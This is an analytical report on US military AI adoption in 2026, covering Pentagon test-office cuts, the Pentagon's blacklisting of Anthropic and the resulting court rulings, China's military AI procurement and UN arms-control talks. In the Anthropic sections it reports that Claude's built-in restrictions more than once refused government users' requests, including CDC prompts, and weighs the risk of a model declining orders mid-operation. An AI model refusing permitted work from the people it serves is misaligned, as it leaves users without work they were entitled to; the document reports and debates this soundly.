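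According to CBS News, Hegseth called much of the office's work "redundant" and said some of its functions did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency". His reasons were partly about speed and partly about cost. The order came seven months before the AI strategy and covered every kind of weapon, so rivalry over AI was probably not its main cause.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

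*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, reports that the office also dropped 99 programmes from its oversight list, including the Army's new rifle. GAO says several factors contributed to these reductions, so the loss of staff may not explain all of them.

Fast-track programmes get the least attention. In 2024 the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of the "middle tier", the Pentagon's faster route for weapons. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route, according to Military Times (2026). These programmes often start with immature technology, so independent testers would have more problems to find in them than in most others. The law doesn't clearly require the office to oversee them, and GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether to require it.

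The law still requires the office to report on major weapons, so Hegseth could not abolish the test report. But the law does not guarantee the office enough staff to do this well, and he could remove most of the civilians who work on it. The cuts also removed senior civilians who, according to GAO, had put the office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programmes. A junior tester who finds a fault in a missile may have much more trouble getting a general to listen than a senior one would.

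GAO's findings concern the quality of oversight and don't establish that the cuts got any AI weapon to troops sooner. Steckler warns that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity may even discourage adoption, as well as endanger soldiers.

### Why software moved faster than weapons

Office software moved faster than weapons. GenAI.mil reached more than half of the Pentagon's workforce within ten months, while Replicator missed its goal after two years and the large drone orders are mostly still plans. Drones need factories, parts, explosives and trained crews, but Google had nothing to manufacture. Staff can also correct a poor travel request written by Gemini, whereas a drone's mistake may kill people on its own side.

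Targeting software could apparently also process targets faster than American forces struck them. Steckler cites an official who said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the Pentagon could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude had raised it to 5,000. That is almost 15 times the average of about 340 targets a day that American forces struck in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Faster software would therefore probably have added few strikes.

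Security approval is a more surprising barrier, because it delayed even the office software. The Pentagon controls much of that process, and Hegseth had named it as a barrier to eliminate. It may have lasted because a security failure would harm the Pentagon directly and soon, by exposing its data, while the harm from a poorly tested weapon may appear only years later, in a war, after the officials responsible have left.

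Steckler expects most of these barriers to remain in peacetime and even in a limited war. He thinks a total war with China would remove most of them, because Congress would provide the money and commanders would stop resisting new tools. Even then, American manufacturers would need replacements for Chinese drone parts that nobody else yet makes in sufficient numbers, and the armed forces would have to redesign their training and supply systems while fighting.

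## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

A company that thinks its AI is too unreliable for a task can refuse to sell it for that use, even if the customer's lawyers and testers are satisfied. The customer may go ahead anyway, as the Pentagon did when Project Maven continued with Palantir after Google left. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder test of whether a supplier can restrain a military, because the Pentagon already depended on Anthropic's model, Claude, and Anthropic wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer and rule out only two uses.

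### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed, military users could have Claude analyse foreign intelligence or help with offensive cyber operations, but could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor block a forbidden use. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

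The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

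Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He said Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

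Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

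At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The next day the United States began bombing Iran, reportedly with Claude still in use.

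Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, only one earlier use of either law is publicly known. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and a difference in the laws' wording affected the outcome.

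| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What it guards against | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it | Acts that sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", "extract data" or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
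| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had abandoned most of its original case. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. But nobody disputed that Anthropic has no access to a model after delivering it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust a company that had been so hostile in the press. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that nothing in Section 3252 let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

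Lin thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential only days before he declared it a threat. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its newer model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly started using Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the act does not require a hostile motive. The majority wrote that it was looking at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining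 to allow it. Under that reading, a company that controls what its model will do can be a risk even if it is completely open about its reasons.

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority was persuaded by evidence that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in an ongoing overseas operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail.

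Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Using the same rules of interpretation and the act's history in Congress, she concluded that the act targets "nefarious actors" who subvert systems through deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk simply by being willing to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers too restrictive. Because she thought the act did not authorise the exclusion, she did not decide whether the exclusion also violated the First Amendment.

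Katsas and Lin disagreed about what had provoked Hegseth. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. The Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. Lin answered a similar argument by noting that the two limits had been in force for two years without any sign of distrust, and that the threats began after the dispute became public.

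Katsas's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, since Anthropic had rejected its new demand to allow all lawful uses. It explains less well why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude in nonmilitary work. Lin's ruling covered that wider boycott and the President's government-wide ban, while the D.C. Circuit ruled only on the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The two decisions therefore conflict less in practice than in reasoning. They allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but not to block Claude's use elsewhere.

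The majority's fear of a sudden refusal is reasonable, but it applies to any company's model. In the main example in the California case, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The military version's monitoring software could not intervene, but the model's training might still lead it to decline an order at a bad moment, and the Pentagon's tests might not reveal this beforehand.

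The war with Iran probably helped the government in court. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". Sullivan expects safeguards such as judicial review to be weaker for armed forces, and here a war did weaken judicial review, at least for a few months.

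On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates points to a narrower purpose. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

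### Who should decide

The best argument for the Pentagon is that military decisions should be made by people who answer to the public. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but Amodei holds no elected office. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier that has become vital to military operations keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

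Such control could also be impractical. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer whose base is under attack can't wait for a company's permission. If each of the eight companies now cleared for the Pentagon's most secret networks had its own list of forbidden uses, planners would have to check eight lists.

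Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer may know its product's faults better than the buyer does. Amodei told Michael that the company proposed the limits because it understood how its models behave and fail, not to second-guess military operations. A tyre company could similarly refuse to certify its car tyres for fighter jets without trying to direct the air force. Anthropic also said that it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to leave.

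This argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Testing can establish whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, and Anthropic could lift that limit if the results improved. Anthropic's main worry about surveillance was that the law permits too much of it, and a more accurate model would make that problem worse. Whether the law permits too much is a political judgement, and elected officials have a stronger claim than Anthropic to make it.

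But "lawful" is also a less stable limit than the Pentagon implies. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it, as the President told it to in June. If a supplier agrees to "any lawful use" in January, the phrase may cover more by December without a vote in Congress.

Neither side's argument requires the other to give way over the contract. The Pentagon can buy from someone else, and Anthropic can decline to sell, as even Lin's ruling assumes. Lawfare took a similar position soon after the designation, concluding that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability but that Hegseth had gone beyond what the law allows. The harder question is what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms, because a supplier's conditions have little effect if keeping them could ruin the company.

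### Moving off Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, or until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from every system. They had not finished by then. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Michael said "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. A preliminary injunction that Lin issued in March may have suspended the original deadline, though it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. Michael was the official responsible for the move, and his forecast does not establish that the remaining work moved on time.

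The delay is some of the best available evidence that the armed forces had come to rely on AI. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the President's order, and the Treasury removed it within a week. They could do this either because their work did not depend on Claude or because they could easily replace it. The Pentagon needed more than six months. Part of that time presumably went to security approvals for the replacements, which delayed even the office version of ChatGPT, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates how much more the Pentagon relied on Claude.

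The Pentagon had moved Maven off Claude months before Michael spoke, which suggests a supplier's leverage is short-lived even where its model matters most. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any company might fall behind its competitors. That lesson will weaken the next supplier's position, since a customer with several models already approved can drop one much faster.

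How much the Pentagon lost by switching is harder to judge. Michael, who had a strong incentive to praise the switch, said that it had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and that Grok was much faster than either. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed missing features, such as access to email, rather than the choice of model. Neither remark is a measurement, and neither includes the time engineers spent replacing Claude.

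Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members had lost contracts and had to re-engineer products they sold to the government because of the restrictions. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Reuters reports that the company says the designation has already cost it billions, but the estimate in the court's order was a forecast that assumed the restrictions would stand, and Lin has since struck most of them down.

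The Pentagon chose to spend half a year replacing Claude because it wanted control over how it used AI. Hegseth himself had praised the model, its terms had not been shown to obstruct a single military operation, and the Pentagon was about to go to war. If adopting the best AI quickly had mattered most, it could have kept Claude under the old terms while it prepared alternatives. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former officials also appealed to competition between nations, but in support of Anthropic. They argued that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

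### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In an internal memo that the news site The Information later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He had just lost the business to a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence about the agreement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contract terms, so a safety layer could restrain the Pentagon more than that contract did if it consists of software that can refuse requests. But such software would also create the danger that worried Katsas, that a model would stop working during an operation, so the Pentagon would have a strong reason to make sure the software rarely refused anything.

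Hegseth's January order is a better guide to which limits rival suppliers could keep. If officials followed it, every new AI contract contains the "any lawful use" clause, so a supplier can forbid only what the law already forbids. Writing such a limit into a contract still has some value, since the company could object if the Pentagon broke it, but it would not preserve either of Anthropic's limits where the law allows the use. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

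Other AI suppliers may have had concerns that they did not press. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes tension in late 2025 between the Pentagon and AI developers generally over who decides how their AI may be used. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though only in their personal capacities. OpenAI and Google have now seen what happened to Anthropic when it held out. Even if the full D.C. Circuit sides with Anthropic, a supplier with similar doubts would have to expect months of litigation, frightened customers and the loss of its Pentagon business, which no court has said it is entitled to keep.

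A supplier's conditions would restrain the Pentagon more if all the leading companies insisted on the same ones, because it could not then switch to another supplier. Competition makes this unlikely, since each company can gain the Pentagon's business when another refuses it. That competition is commercial and would exist without China, although fear of China makes the Pentagon more demanding.

Congress could settle the matter by writing limits into law. These would bind every supplier, so no company could gain an advantage by being less scrupulous than its competitors. Legislation would also answer the Pentagon's objection that unelected executives are making the rules. But the 2026 defence act predates the dispute, and the further AI rules approved by a Senate panel are not yet law. Until Congress passes such limits, "any lawful use" leaves much of the decision to the Pentagon.

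## China's military adoption and the limits both rivals accept

The case for adopting military AI quickly rests on the beliefs that China's armed forces are racing to adopt AI and that the Chinese government would accept no limits on it. Outsiders can partly check both beliefs, because China's armed forces publish thousands of requests to suppliers and Chinese diplomats have taken part in talks about limits on AI in war.

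### "Intelligentized" warfare and military-civil fusion

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide their modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanisation provided modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and "informatization" linked them through digital networks. The third phase, "intelligentization", uses AI to analyse data from those networks, speed up decisions and automate some operations.

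This fits the PLA's theory of how to beat a strong enemy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that the PLA wants to paralyse such an enemy by striking the sensors, communication links and headquarters that hold its forces together. AI is supposed to find those weak points and help commanders hit them quickly.

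Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. The PLA needs them because the state-owned defence conglomerates have struggled to develop AI. The Pentagon also gets its best models from civilian companies, but Beijing adds subsidies and tax incentives for adapting products to military use, according to *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by CSET researchers. The policy's effect is uncertain. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned companies are still the leading suppliers in AI-related procurement. Newer private suppliers also seem to play a substantial part, but CSET could not tell whether the policy was the reason.

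### What the PLA asks its suppliers for

Probasco and her colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software that could detect American ships and submarines, predict social unrest from news and social media, recognise people by how they walk or generate deepfakes.

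Many of the PLA's projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Western software purchases are a fairer comparison than the Pentagon's major weapons programmes, which take far longer, because the researchers found no requests for weapons of that kind. NATO bought Maven in six months, and Hegseth gave his "pace-setting projects" six months to show their first results, a deadline they missed. By that standard the PLA is quick, though not unusually so, and a deadline in a request does not prove that the supplier met it.

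The PLA's own procurement rules slow it down. Many requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the youngest companies.

PLA units have nevertheless asked for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023. McFaul and Bresnick give several examples in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions, and a further request concerned propaganda and "psychological attack".

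It is less clear how common such requests are. A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating the use of DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Qwen, a competing model from Alibaba. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens in six months. Both numbers are small compared with the thousands of AI-related requests the PLA publishes each year, but tenders may understate the use of a model that anyone can download. DeepSeek could hardly take the stand that Anthropic took, because it has already given its model away and has little left to withhold.

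In May 2025 a PLA laboratory also requested 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are subject to US export controls, to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Sixteen chips are enough to run and adapt an existing model, but not to build a leading one, which companies train on thousands. According to McFaul and Bresnick, China's most capable models come from commercial companies rather than the government. The procurement records are therefore evidence that the PLA wants to use AI, but little evidence of whether its demand speeds capability growth.

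### Obstacles that Chinese officers describe

Chinese officers and engineers are often less confident than the procurement requests suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024) examines 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these writers thought the PLA was behind the United States and complained of poor data management, weak testing standards and communications that might fail in an intense war.

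Many were also wary of relying on AI they could not trust. They worried that it might fire on Chinese troops, kill civilians or start a war, and CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* reports that some feared nuclear escalation. American testers and commanders raise similar objections. However, the articles are several years old, and their writers do not decide what the PLA deploys.

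Data may be the PLA's hardest problem to solve with money. AI models need pictures of enemy equipment to recognise it and recordings of radar signals to identify radars. Ukraine gathers this data in combat every day, while the PLA has little combat experience and lacks many of these datasets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* cites PLA media as saying that the "availability and interpretability of the data are poor". Exercises can supply some of the missing data, but the troops playing the enemy can only guess what a real one would do.

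China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and that distrust could make its adoption of AI either slow or reckless. They hope decision-support systems will make up for officers who have seldom fought. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suggests that centralised decision-making may keep the PLA from using these systems well. If a battalion commander has to wait for permission from headquarters, a faster recommendation will not help him much. But leaders who trust software more than their own officers might also let it replace the officers' judgement, a danger that *China's AI Arsenal* warns of.

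Corruption is another obstacle. Gregory Allen of CSIS, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says much of China's AI investment goes to companies with better political connections than technical skills. The Communist Party has responded to military corruption with purges. In June 2024 it expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run the department that buys the PLA's equipment. Purges might eventually make procurement more honest, but in the meantime they give officials who have seen their superiors removed a good reason to avoid signing unusual contracts.

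Chips are also in short supply. Bresnick says China still depends on foreign semiconductors for its most advanced AI and American export controls have held it back to some degree. The PLA now requires domestic technology in many of its requests, which makes it less vulnerable to those controls but may leave it with worse chips.

### What outsiders cannot see

A request shows what the PLA wanted, but not whether a supplier delivered it, whether it worked or whether any unit came to rely on it. Classified purchases do not appear in the data. For the same two years, CSET counted 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards, less than a third of the number of requests. Many requests may not have led to contracts, or the PLA may not publish every award. Other researchers would have trouble checking CSET's findings, because the requests are no longer online and CSET withholds its references to them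 as sensitive.

CSET's researchers describe this evidence with varying caution. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, they say they cannot determine how far the PLA is succeeding in adopting AI. *China's AI Arsenal*, published a month later, concludes from procurement requests that "the PLA is delivering", and McFaul and Bresnick say there is little doubt that it is moving quickly to deploy military AI. The first description fits the records best, because they are good evidence that the PLA is experimenting broadly and urgently but almost no evidence that AI has spread through its forces.

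American writers cite the Chinese programmes as a reason to hurry. *China's AI Arsenal* urges Washington to "prototype with greater urgency" and notes that the PLA, like the Pentagon with Replicator, has asked for large quantities of small, cheap drones. Replicator fell far short of its target, so if the PLA was responding to it, it was responding mostly to an announcement, and Americans are now using that response to justify moving faster.

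Qi Haotian of Peking University describes the same cycle from the Chinese side in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University. Qi writes that each country sees the other's deployments as pressure and tries to match or exceed them, and that the two could "win the race but lose security". Qi thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both countries also want to shift the balance in their own favour.

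He also credits the Pentagon with restraint, and his main example is Directive 3000.09. The collection came out in June 2026, the same month President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive and remove barriers to deployment. That order would have made it harder for a Chinese official to argue for similar rules at home.

### The nuclear statement and the US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua calls this "a clear red line".

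This limit between rivals is real but narrow, because it leaves both countries free to use AI to detect incoming missiles, analyse intelligence or plan strikes. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack and a president ordered retaliation, a human would still have made the decision. Qi similarly argues that AI enters nuclear command systems in so many places that the danger goes well beyond who orders a launch. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in these systems is unrealistic.

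The agreement was probably possible because neither government had to give up much. Leaders have strong reasons of their own not to let software start a nuclear war. The two governments also have no way to check each other's compliance.

After President Trump returned to office, the two sides said at a 2025 meeting in Busan that they would continue to cooperate on AI. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a new government dialogue. That month Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) treats this as a sign that the rivals agree about the worst dangers. But the protocol was still only a plan, and even if completed it would not restrict what either army does with AI,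 because it is aimed at third parties.

In *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, Yang (2026) reports that in July the head of the UN's disarmament research institute was still calling for the US and China to discuss AI in warfare. Some Chinese advisers would rather wait. Sun recommends building on the nuclear principle, for instance by persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, rather than rushing into substantive military talks.

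Qi makes a more ambitious proposal for a channel that officials could use during an incident to establish whether an apparent AI malfunction is real, how far it has spread and whether somebody has faked it. They would discuss blame later. Two countries could run such a channel without competing any less, which makes it easier to agree on than a ban but also means it would not slow adoption.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

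Most governments want stricter limits than these. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Support for a new agreement grew during 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of a draft text rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during one week in March. In September the convention's expert group adopted its final report, which the United States and Russia had helped to weaken, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*),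 though supporting a resolution commits a state to much less than a treaty would.

The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Fifty states led by Ireland had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s reporting. The United States preferred to let each country control its own weapons in line with existing humanitarian law. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

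Løvold describes how the proposal weakened during the last night. Its supporters began with a legally binding protocol, but by the early hours of Saturday they were offering to "negotiate" an "instrument" whose legal force states would settle later. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone from the text. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and have until 2028 to do so.

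Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he sees the result as a victory for Russia and the United States. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome similarly, but also quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called it a "significant achievement". Her description is generous, since Russia and the United States can each still veto any binding rule.

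China was less obstructive, at least in public. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States as the opponents. Qi says Beijing favours broadly accepted rules on military AI under the UN. But China has defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that few armies would want them anyway. In a 2022 working paper for these talks, it listed the features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it could expand its own abilities by learning.

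China may also have found it easy to sound cooperative while others blocked agreement. Its willingness to accept a serious limit remains untested, partly because of the American veto. An American official can still argue that Russia would have refused in any case, but the Geneva talks do not prove that China rejects all limits.

### Why some limits on weapons hold

Rivals have limited weapons before, with mixed results. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre attribute these results to whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States are more willing to give up a weapon if it seems horrible or destabilising and has little military value. Most governments have renounced poison gas, but the nuclear powers keep their far more destructive arsenals because they consider them uniquely useful.

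A limit is easier to maintain if it is clear, states can avoid breaking it by accident, they can check on each other, and few of them have to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union managed complicated missile treaties partly because only two countries had to agree. Each relied on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance with some of those treaties.

The ban on blinding lasers has held. It is part of the same convention under which states have discussed autonomous weapons, and it prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies lost little because lasers for other purposes remain legal, and states agreed on the ban before they had come to depend on blinding lasers.

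Restraint on bombing cities failed in the Second World War. Britain and Germany both began by attacking only military targets, largely because they feared retaliation. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then launched the Blitz. Bombers were too valuable to give up, and a rule that allowed them to attack some targets but not others was easy to break by accident.

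The table applies some of these conditions to four possible limits on military AI.

| Possible limit | What armies would give up | Whether rivals could check | States that would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides on any use of nuclear weapons | Very little | Hardly at all | The nuclear powers |
| No autonomous weapons | A lot, especially where jamming is common | Hardly at all | Many |
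| No small armed drones, with or without AI | An enormous amount | More easily | Many |
| Rules for how uncrewed ships behave near other ships | Little | Yes, by watching them | Two, to begin with |

Limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify and hard to define. A drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that waits for a pilot's command. Inspectors could examine its software, but the army could install a different version after they left. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that devices on the weapons could alert inspectors to any change, although the technology is not ready and armies would have to tolerate constant monitoring. Defining the weapons is also difficult because, under the Pentagon's rules, two drones with identical software can fall into different categories.

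States could avoid the software problem by limiting hardware they can see. If they feared swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, much as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missiles and not just those with nuclear warheads. Lamberth and Scharre mention this option, but both armies in Ukraine now depend on such drones, which makes a ban almost unthinkable.

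A ban on autonomous weapons will become harder to agree as more armies come to rely on them. The weapons are still rare, so countries would give up less by banning them now than later. But Russia already fields the V2U, which apparently picks its own targets, and Russia is also the country that would not accept the word "negotiate".

Lamberth and Scharre find that a limit's legal status makes little difference to whether it lasts. Countries broke binding treaties on poison gas in the First World War, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint over anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. States usually observe limits because they fear that a rival will respond in kind. A non-binding agreement in 2028 could still be useful if it clearly specified which weapons states should not use. The vagueness of the Geneva mandate may be a bigger problem than its lack of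 legal force.

Even a strong treaty could leave out the AI that armies already use most heavily to choose targets. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes the Geneva talks, which concern only autonomous weapons and so exclude decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven. A limit on these systems would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider watching an air strike cannot tell whether the officer who approved it took an hour to decide or 20 seconds.

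The most promising limit in the table, and the least ambitious, is Lamberth and Scharre's proposed agreement on incidents between autonomous vessels, inspired by a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent clashes at sea. It could set out how an uncrewed ship should behave near other ships, and how an armed one should signal before it escalates. Each side could check compliance by watching the other's ships, and both could still build as many as they wanted.

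## Whether rivalry drives AI capability or only its use

The limits that governments discussed in Geneva concern what armies do with AI. Even the strictest would leave companies free to build the better models that short-timeline forecasters worry about most. Rivalry between the United States and China could speed capability growth if governments paid for the research or removed rules that slow it. Rivalry could also slow the research, because officials may fear that a rival will steal or misuse what American companies discover.

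### Defence as a customer

The Pentagon's four AI contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $200 million each, or $800 million together. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the leading technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. If the total is $200 billion, the lowest figure consistent with that description, the four contracts would equal 0.4% of the companies' spending. The comparison is rough because the $200 billion isn't tied to a particular year. But the contract values are ceilings, and Anthropic's covered two years, so the real share is probably smaller.

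Private fundraising is on a similar scale. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, 150 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Anthropic's leaked share-sale prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, which defence work alone would not justify.

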